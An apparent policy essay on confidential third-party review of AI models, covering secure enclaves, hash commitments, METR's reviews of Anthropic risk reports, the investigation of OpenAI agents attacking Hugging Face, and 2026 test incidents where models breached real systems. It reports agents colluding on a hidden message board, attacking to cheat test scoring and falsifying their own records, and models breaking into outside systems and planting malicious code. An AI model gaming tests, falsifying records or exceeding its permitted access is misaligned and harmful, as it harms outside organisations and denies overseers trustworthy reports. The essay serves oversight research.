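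- **Expert-routing analysis** shows which parts of the model handle a given input. Many large models consist partly of "experts", only a few of which are active at any moment.
- **Input gradients** show how the model's output would respond to small changes in the input. They can speed up the search for inputs that defeat its safeguards.

An example with invented numbers shows what the controlled exit can protect. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the exit lets out no more than 10 megabytes a day. The time needed to copy out all the weights would be:

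10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per day = 100,000 days

That is about 274 years, so the limit protects the weights. But it doesn't protect the ideas behind them, because a written description of a new kind of architecture might take up only 5 kilobytes, or 0.05% of the first day's allowance.

An evaluator who receives all the numbers from one layer can count them to learn how wide the model is. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. An evaluator could memorise a fact this small, so companies would still need to trust the people involved.

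Lowering the limit would do little to protect ideas, and it would soon hinder evaluators. If the same model had 100 layers, and each produced 16,000 two-byte numbers for every fragment of text, one fragment would produce 3.2 megabytes of activations. The daily allowance would then cover only three fragments. Evaluators would have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave and take out summaries. A size limit would not separate safety findings from trade secrets, so someone would also have to check what the summaries contained.

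According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the interface for evaluators still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain has tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model in an enclave with vllm-lens, a tool from the AI Security Institute for studying a model's computations. The enclave's protections slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with about 5–7% for running a model normally.

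McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, conclude that this is good enough. Their percentages leave out the delay from the tool itself. In one set of measurements, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave's protections, nearly five times as long. They expect that a better-designed tool could remove some of the delay. A slowdown of this size seems acceptable for a short investigation but would add a lot of time to a large set of tests.

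*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers now broadly agree that secure infrastructure can give outsiders deeper access to models. It also notes a gap between the systems that are possible and those in use.

### Proving that a report has not changed

Hashes are also useful after a test is over. In a cryptographic commitment, someone publishes a document's hash but keeps the document secret, so that they can later prove what it contained. Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of a finished report on 1 March, and the company removes some passages before the public version appears in April. If a court obtains the original two years later, it can calculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that nobody has changed the original since 1 March.

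This could help when a company edits a report, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident. If the researchers had published a hash of their own draft, they could later have proved what it said, if they were allowed to show someone the draft. The AI Security Institute could also publish hashes of its test plans. When it released a plan, readers could check that nobody had rewritten it after seeing the results.

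A commitment shows only that a report is unchanged, so the hash of a false report will still match. An evaluator could also commit to two reports with opposite conclusions and later reveal the more convenient one, so it should say publicly how many reports it has written. Short documents need extra protection because people can guess their contents. If a document contained only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the document before hashing it prevents this.

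### Questions the tools leave open

An evaluator can follow every step correctly and still test a different model from the one customers use. An attestation identifies the program in the enclave, but it identifies the model only if that program also hashes the weights. The evaluator also needs a trustworthy hash of the public model to compare with the result. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing else about it. This would help honest companies keep accurate records, but a dishonest one could give two models the same ID.

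Attestation of the model on the company's own servers would be stronger evidence. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test of this idea on two servers with eight chips each. Even if the weights match, the model could behave differently, because the company can change its instructions, its filters or how it chooses each word. In a double-blind evaluation, the approved list prevents the hidden code from leaking the questions, but the code could still change the answers, for example by making the model more cautious than usual.

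Another approach is to check what a company's computers do over a longer period. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic as evidence of the computers' work. The company would keep the records and give inspectors only their hashes, which would reveal any changes to them. Inspectors could later select records at random and have them checked in a secure environment. The design does not require a chip that both sides trust, but it depends on guards and inspections to ensure the equipment is wired correctly.

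A secure enclave also doesn't improve a bad test. If the questions are too easy or the grading is careless, secrecy makes those flaws harder to find. MLCommons partly avoids this problem by having working groups draw up its hazard categories and grading criteria, though few of their members see the questions. It could also publish the questions once it stops using them, with a hash released earlier to prove they are the originals.

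Companies could also publish only their best results. Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before it released Llama 4, according to research by Singh and colleagues that MINT Research checked. A company could do the same with double-blind evaluations. In the 2024 trial, both sides could read the software's log of every action. Publishing the number of tests recorded in such a log would make such selection easier to notice.

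Open-ended investigation is harder in an enclave, because both sides have to approve each calculation before it runs, and investigators often don't know what they need until they see something strange. If each new request took 28 minutes, as the whole process did in 2024, twenty requests would take more than nine hours, even with everyone on the call. The glass-box interface would help by letting evaluators choose freely among measurements the company had already approved, but it wouldn't let them add new ones.

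OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outsiders could query a non-public dataset. Evaluators could use a system like this to check whether a model's impressive answer had appeared in its training data.

*Auditor in a box* suggests putting a trusted AI model inside the enclave as a go-between. Both sides would let it examine their secrets, and it would report only its conclusions. This would be more flexible, because the model could follow up a surprising result without asking people to approve every step. But both sides would have to trust its judgement, and an evaluator might reasonably worry that it had the same blind spots as the model being tested. The go-between would also see only the records people put in the enclave, so it could not replace private conversations with employees.

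## What have confidential reviews found, and how much could readers check?

Outsiders have completed several reviews of AI companies by reading confidential documents, questioning staff and sometimes working at the companies' offices. Readers can check some of the published conclusions against public evidence but must take others almost entirely on trust.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

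According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and samples of Anthropic's test data. They also used an "assurance checklist" to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, then followed up on particular points, such as whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. METR itself had to rely on Anthropic's word for some of them.

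Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions. METR thought that they were justified and that only two affected its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's advice, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers, but did not publish the details.

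The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6. A small METR team received the risk report on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later and submitted the review for Anthropic's publication check on 4 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the team saw a draft internal critique and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of the team's questions.

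METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections to Anthropic's reasoning. One was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests as tests, in which case its good behaviour would be weaker evidence. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from those tests. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

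For that limit Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Even without that problem, the sample was too small to show much. If 17% of all employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would still include nobody who thought so about one time in twenty.

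Readers can check this criticism against the original answers, which Anthropic published, but not the private evidence that changed METR's mind on other points. For example, Anthropic had tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed mistakes.

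METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anyone can check that evidence, but it is weaker against patient sabotage than against clumsy sabotage.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of the review with a list of the differences, and advised readers to use the first, which assesses the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see what Anthropic fixed and judge whether METR dropped objections too easily.

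METR was more critical of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its conclusions there. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

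SecureBio, which still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, did its pilot review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an earlier risk report. The subject also makes the review harder to check, because SecureBio could not responsibly print the test questions or the model's most useful answers even if Anthropic wanted complete openness. A second group of biologists with the same access could check SecureBio's judgement far better than the public could.

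### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three investigators worked at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

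Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI never intended them to have. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Agents had also falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts.

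The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full chains of thought. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for the data they wanted.

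Three people could never have read it all. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Suppose the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading all 1,300 would take:

1,300 × 1,500,000 ÷ 250 = 7.8 million minutes

That is 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They took no other payment.

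One AI agent mistakenly left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the AI's findings were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

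GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, did most of this analysis. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they admitted they might have missed a lie. They checked its work by hand where they could and thought some errors probably remained.

The extra days made a large difference. During the second visit, the investigators sampled messages about the attack and found that most came from agents whose transcripts they did not have. OpenAI later repeated the analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They could then link 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had, and concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity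 on the board. The sample alone supports a figure of about 95% or more, and AI agents did the matching, but coverage was still far higher than the earlier 30%. The investigators also discovered the falsified records during the third visit.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates and suggested one of the questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had said in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

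Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, objected to the report's narrow scope and to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people again. Another thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's own account.

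Both were partly right. The report gives good evidence about what the agents did during a few days in July, including many details that embarrassed OpenAI, but it gives readers little basis for judging whether the company could have prevented the attack or has made another one less likely.

The investigators' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only thirty word for word. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and some information about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say they made the changes to structure and tone themselves, in response to OpenAI's comments.

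The report was detailed enough for readers to check press coverage against it. Axios wrote that "thousands" of agents had collaborated on the message board, but the report gives the investigators' count as about 1,200.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

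The researchers found several weaknesses in the system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using in practice, but METR and Redwood did not verify this. Their review covered the system only as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. A reader in October therefore knew the old system had problems, but not how well the new one worked. METR's possible reassessment could settle that question if it covers the same weaknesses.

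Keeping the long report private made sense, because a detailed list of gaps in a monitoring system could help someone evade it. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* says the pilot was never intended to give the public a full view of the system. But OpenAI could have protected the details and still let the researchers say whether it had cut anything important from the summary.

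The summary is most believable where it is unfavourable, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to want these weaknesses made public. Readers can be fairly confident that the weaknesses existed, but they have much less reason to assume that the summary mentions every serious problem.

### Who could stop publication?

The three reviews of 2026 whose terms are best known gave the companies different powers:

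| Review | Company's power over publication | What the reviewers could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 risk report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it entirely | That the review was taking place, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work | Whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report did not describe |
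| OpenAI's monitoring system | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |

Anthropic's veto was the broadest of these powers, but using it would have been awkward. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if no review had appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto, and its only redaction changed some wording to reveal less about how it had trained Opus 4.6. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

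A company that can quietly redact a report is harder to catch, because readers still receive a report and it may look complete.

### How much is a clean report worth?

An example with invented numbers shows how much damage hidden findings can do. Suppose outside reviewers examine 100 AI companies, 20 of which have a serious flaw. They catch 80% of the flaws and wrongly report a flaw at 5% of the sound companies.

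They will find 16 of the 20 flaws and raise 4 false alarms among the 80 sound companies, which makes 20 adverse reports and 80 clean ones. Four of the clean reports will be about companies whose flaws the reviewers missed, so for a reader, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 5%.

Now suppose half of the companies with adverse reports have them rewritten as clean ones. Of the 90 reports that are now clean, 12 hide a flaw (4 that the reviewers missed and 8 that they found), so a clean report leaves about a 13% chance of a flaw. If all of the companies with adverse reports do this, all 100 reports are clean and 20 hide a flaw. The chance is back to 20%, so readers learn nothing from a clean report.

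If *s* is the share of adverse findings that companies turn into clean reports, the chance of a flaw behind a clean report is:

(0.04 + 0.16*s*) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20*s*)

Readers usually don't know *s*. If they suspect it is high, they will trust even unaltered clean reports less. An honest company therefore benefits from giving up the power to suppress findings, because its good results will be more convincing.

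Disclosing that a finding was withheld restores much of the lost information. Suppose companies can still hide half of the adverse findings, but reviewers can add a note saying that the company withheld a conclusion. Ten reports will have this note, and 8 of them will be about companies with a flaw, so the chance of a flaw is 80% for a report with the note. For a clean report without one, it falls back to 5%. Readers can then tell which companies probably have a flaw, though not what the flaw is.

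Companies also redact reports for innocent reasons. Suppose they remove trade secrets from 20 of the 80 clean reports, and one of those 20 companies has a flaw the reviewers missed. If the reviewers may say only that the company removed something, the same note will appear on 30 reports, 9 of them about companies with a flaw. A company whose report carries the note then has a 30% chance of having a flaw, so the note is a useful warning but unfair to most of the companies that receive it. Letting the reviewers say whether a redaction affected their conclusions would again separate the innocent redactions from the others.

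METR now puts such a statement at the top of some of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, none of the companies removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The Hugging Face report has a similar statement. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version of the report left out, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurance checklist. He said these cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

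These statements help only if the evaluators are free to make unfavourable ones. Readers of the monitoring review's summary could not be sure of that freedom, so they could not assume that nothing had been redacted just because the summary didn't mention redactions.

A company can also weaken a review by restricting the reviewers' access, and the freedom to publish cannot make up for that. If restricted access means that the reviewers in the example catch only 40% of flaws, they will miss 12 instead of 4. They will then issue 88 clean reports, about 14% of which will have missed a flaw. That is roughly as bad as letting companies hide half of the adverse findings.

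### What makes a secret finding more credible?

**A second team with the same access** can reduce the chance that a flaw has gone unnoticed. In the example, if the two teams made their mistakes independently, two clean reports would leave about a 1% chance of a flaw. If the second team would miss exactly the same flaws as the first, the chance would stay at 5%.

Anthropic has arranged something close to this. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company published an internal review alongside METR's. Both teams saw the unredacted report, but one worked for Anthropic and both relied heavily on evidence the company had collected. If Anthropic had run an experiment badly, both could easily have missed it. A researcher from METR and one from Redwood jointly reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system, so readers could not compare separate conclusions.

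AI assistants can share blind spots too. In its Opus 4.6 review, METR had advised Anthropic to use several models for important checks, partly in case one model missed something or colluded with another. A few months later, the Hugging Face investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had very little time, and they did not report whether they could have used another company's model. Running even a sample of the transcripts through such a model would have given readers a useful comparison.

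**Stated limits** help readers separate a review's well-supported findings from its weaker ones. The Hugging Face investigators said that they could not rule out successful tampering with the records, that they had lacked time to read much of the AI's analysis on some subjects, and that agents had probably communicated in a few places the investigators had not seen. A short review of a complicated system that mentions no limits deserves more suspicion than one that lists them, even though listing weaknesses may make a report look worse.

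Testable predictions are valuable because readers can check them without seeing the secret evidence. METR complained that Anthropic had made few such predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If the company had named ten tasks it expected the model to fail, outsiders could have tested the model on them after release.

The Hugging Face investigators tested some of their own work this way. They had estimated when agents took particular actions, since the transcripts did not record the times. OpenAI then gave them the correct times for 20 actions, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. This is good evidence that their timeline was generally accurate, but it does not show what the agents' motives were.

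Some predictions would reveal confidential information. An evaluator could commit to these by publishing their hashes, as with a finished report, and publish all the predictions later.

Reviewers can also comment on a test before anyone knows its final result, which makes it harder to favour a method because of the answer it gives. OpenAI did something like this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It planned to train a model to be dangerous and measure how dangerous it became. According to METR (2025), OpenAI showed outside reviewers a draft of the method, a description of the training data and early results from a different model. METR made 17 recommendations, but it did not assess or endorse the decision to release the weights.

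**A record of unwelcome findings** shows that an evaluator is able and willing to publish bad news. In the example, an honest reviewer would write an adverse report about one company in five, so the chance of ten clean reports in a row would be about 11%, and the chance of twenty about 1%. A long run of clean reports would therefore suggest that the companies were unusually safe, the reviewer was missing problems, or someone was hiding them.

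METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and helped to report weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, but it depends on companies for access. The Hugging Face investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to examine future incidents had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they did not say which ones.

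## What security risks do evaluators create?

Evaluators who learn a company's secrets may expose them. AI companies cited this risk as a reason to tightly control embedded evaluators. Another danger became public in the summer of 2026, when three companies and a government institute disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of external tests and acted against real organisations.

### How access leads to leaks

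Each person with access to an unreleased model might take a bribe, be tricked into giving away a password, or talk carelessly. A thief could copy any transcripts and login details saved on a laptop. A misconfigured network can leak data, and an intruder may get in months after a project ends through an account that nobody closed.

An evaluator who only sends questions to a model on the company's servers cannot leak its weights, because the evaluator never has them. But someone who stole the evaluator's login could collect enough answers to train an imitation. Training methods are harder to keep secret because people can remember them. Hazardous results, such as notes on defeating a model's safeguards, can leak from an evaluator's computers even if the company's security is perfect.

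In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

Testing can also expose the evaluator's secrets to the model. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If a model runs on its developer's servers, its inferences about the testers could end up there.

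### The RUSI study

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and its Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. Google supported the project. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Members of the taskforce and other specialists reviewed drafts before RUSI published the study in May 2026.

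Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Companies decide case by case, their security expectations differ, and their agreements use different terms for levels of access. The researchers think this uncertainty makes developers restrict access out of caution, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

The study's main product is a table that rates the risk of combining different kinds of access with different kinds of harm. It rates a combination as high risk if the attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to change a model's internals was rated the most dangerous, since an intruder could plant a hidden flaw that affected every later user. Asking the model questions was among the safest, although no form of access was free of risk.

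Access to training data was rated a high risk for both accidental exposure and helping a rival reconstruct the company's methods, but evaluators often need this information.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* identifies stolen logins and accounts left open after a project ends as particular concerns in access control, because both make other risks worse. It recommends passwords and keys that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, and an assessment of each evaluator's security before it receives access. It also recommends that companies and evaluators agree on common terms, limit access to what each test needs, and share information about security incidents. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

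The researchers based their risk ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and did not inspect any evaluator's security. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples come from outside AI evaluation. In one, thieves stole access tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy its customers' data. The study is a useful guide to what could go wrong, but it contains little evidence of how often evaluators leak anything.

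The study also makes developers responsible for all the technical controls and leaves none for evaluators to manage alone. This suits tests that run on a company's own servers, but it suits that summer's incidents less well because they began in environments that evaluators had built. Most of the study's risk categories also concern damage to a company's models or secrets, while the victims in July were outsiders.

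### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun in one of OpenAI's own tests, not at an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched its records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and all six involved test environments from Irregular, a security-testing company.

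Anthropic's instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another case, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

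The earliest incidents dated from April, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic acknowledged that either company might have caught it by testing the internet connections beforehand, watching the tests as they ran, or reading the records more carefully. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get repairs done, but it doesn't establish which company had agreed to check the connection.

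Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It notified Irregular and started contacting the three organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic did not name any of the three, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing.

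On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet, according to a statement OpenAI published on 4 August (OpenAI 2026). In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website. Anthropic described the same kind of coincidence in one of its own incidents. Neither company named the website, so outsiders cannot tell whether both incidents involved the same one.

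According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also breached an outside company during a security test, and Meta blamed a configuration error by the same firm, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular traced the incident to the fault Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular, a well-funded specialist valued at $450 million in 2025, tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta, so a single fault in its test environments could affect all three.

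Irregular paused the evaluations, and OpenAI said the firm had since added safeguards. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tests and would not restore access until it had a new way to contain them (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Irregular's response, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test because real attackers have it.

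AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately opened its internet connection for the exercise. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

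AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It had switched off the companies' filters against hacking, given the agents internet access, and not told them what they could do with it. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Nobody was monitoring the tests live, and AISI only discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. AISI said these settings were common practice and that it had been too slow to reconsider them as models improved, though it was better placed than almost anyone to know how much they had improved.

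AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days later. AISI informed GitHub, where the agents had been active, before publishing its account. It also released a 35-page technical report that lists five possible contributing factors, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The firm notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the models' power, which would be an odd motive for AISI because it sells no models and was describing its own mistakes.

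AISI has since required staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It also promised live monitoring that can block forbidden actions, extra checks that tasks are solvable, and an audit of past tests. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work still to do. AISI and Anthropic both planned to have METR review what had happened.

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all publicly disclosed these incidents within about a week of learning about them. Noticing them took longer, at least in the tests run with Irregular.

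### What OpenAI asked of outside testers

In its 4 August statement, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing over the coming weeks. The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk tests, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, monitoring, handling passwords and keys, and when to stop a test, and to give evaluators a clearer process for reporting incidents.

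Three days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra and said it would give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. Neither statement lists these controls or says evaluators must adopt them. As of August, OpenAI had promised rules for outside cyber evaluations but had not published any.

OpenAI has good reason to ask for an isolated network before it supplies a model without its usual filters. But if it can also refuse to weaken a safeguard, it can limit what evaluators learn about the model, which could greatly reduce their independence.

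Security monitoring could also conflict with keeping evaluators' questions confidential. For its internal work on Astra, OpenAI introduced automated monitors that read the model's chain of thought and can trigger a security response. If OpenAI extended them to outside tests, they would read the model's reasoning about the evaluators' questions. Evaluators could run such monitors themselves if they agreed with OpenAI on what should stop a test.

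OpenAI said it would bring together evaluators, government institutes and other AI companies to develop shared practices. Irregular began writing a paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI planned to take part. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that the industry probably needs new best practices. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought that keeping models off the internet during tests was a basic precaution. His criticism fits Irregular, whose machines had an unintended internet connection. Fredrikson's point applies better to AISI, which had followed a common practice that was no longer safe.

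### What each safeguard prevents and costs

Vetting can keep out spies, thieves and people with serious conflicts of interest. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for evaluators' staff, and OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* already requires suppliers to vet and train their personnel. Vetting does little to prevent mistakes such as the open connection at Irregular. If the company under test does the vetting, it also threatens evaluators' independence, because the company could reject a harsh critic and give security as the reason. An outside body could carry out the checks and tell the company only whether each person had passed.

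Company-issued devices keep confidential files off evaluators' own laptops, and the company can disable the devices when the work ends. Staff from METR at Anthropic and from Apollo at OpenAI use such devices. But a company may be able to see everything on a machine it manages, including an unfinished report or a message between evaluators about a suspicious document. Evaluators also lose their notes when they return the machine, which would matter if the company later disputed their findings. Evaluators could draft on a separate device that holds no raw company data, and agree in advance that someone will preserve their working notes.

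An escort can stop a visitor from photographing a screen or wandering into an unrelated project, but can't stop them from remembering what they read. OpenAI staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers who tested its monitoring system. But escorts may hear every question and notice which answers interest the evaluators. Employees are less likely to criticise a manager when a colleague is listening. Evaluators can also work only when an escort is free, which matters if they have just a few days on site. A company could limit escorts to its most sensitive areas and leave evaluators alone for interviews.

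Logging helps a company notice a stolen password or someone collecting answers to copy a model, and it lets investigators reconstruct what went wrong. Anthropic found the April incidents in July only because it had kept records of the tests. But a full log may reveal the test questions, which is why AISI asks companies not to record its tests. A monitor can detect some problems without storing the questions. AISI's first warning, for example, was unusual traffic leaving its network. The evaluator could keep the full transcripts and open them to the company or an independent investigator after an incident.

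Bans on serving two companies at once stop evaluators from carrying one company's methods to a competitor, even by accident. But they could also make evaluators much less independent, because an evaluator with only one client would struggle if it lost that client. Such an evaluator would also find it harder to make comparisons like the one in METR's report on AI agents used inside four companies. Anthropic and OpenAI discussed a milder version with evaluators, which would have applied only to individuals embedded at a company and not to their whole organisation. Under that version, METR could send different people to each company if it had enough qualified staff.

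Irregular's case supports arguments both for and against banning evaluators from serving several clients. If Irregular had worked for only one client, its error could not have affected any others. But because it worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, a warning from Anthropic reached OpenAI through Irregular two days later. Separate evaluators with the same fault might never have made the connection.

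Logging is the only one of these five measures that would have done much to stop the July incidents, and only if someone had been reading the logs. Isolating the network and watching the tests live would have helped far more. An evaluator can do both itself without showing the company its questions or drafts, so they reduce its independence very little. They can make a test less realistic, as Irregular objects, but a simulated internet or a short list of permitted websites would preserve some of the realism.

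### Is security a pretext?

Companies have an interest in overstating the risk, since the rules that protect their secrets can also protect them from criticism. There is little public evidence of leaks by evaluators. Apart from LLaMA, the examples that Hurel and colleagues give mostly involve suppliers, ordinary customers or employees. In one, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI computing centres. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that evaluators are safe, because companies may keep such leaks quiet and few outsiders had deep access until recently.

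A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how much risk a few evaluators might add. Suppose each person with access to a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people have access, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

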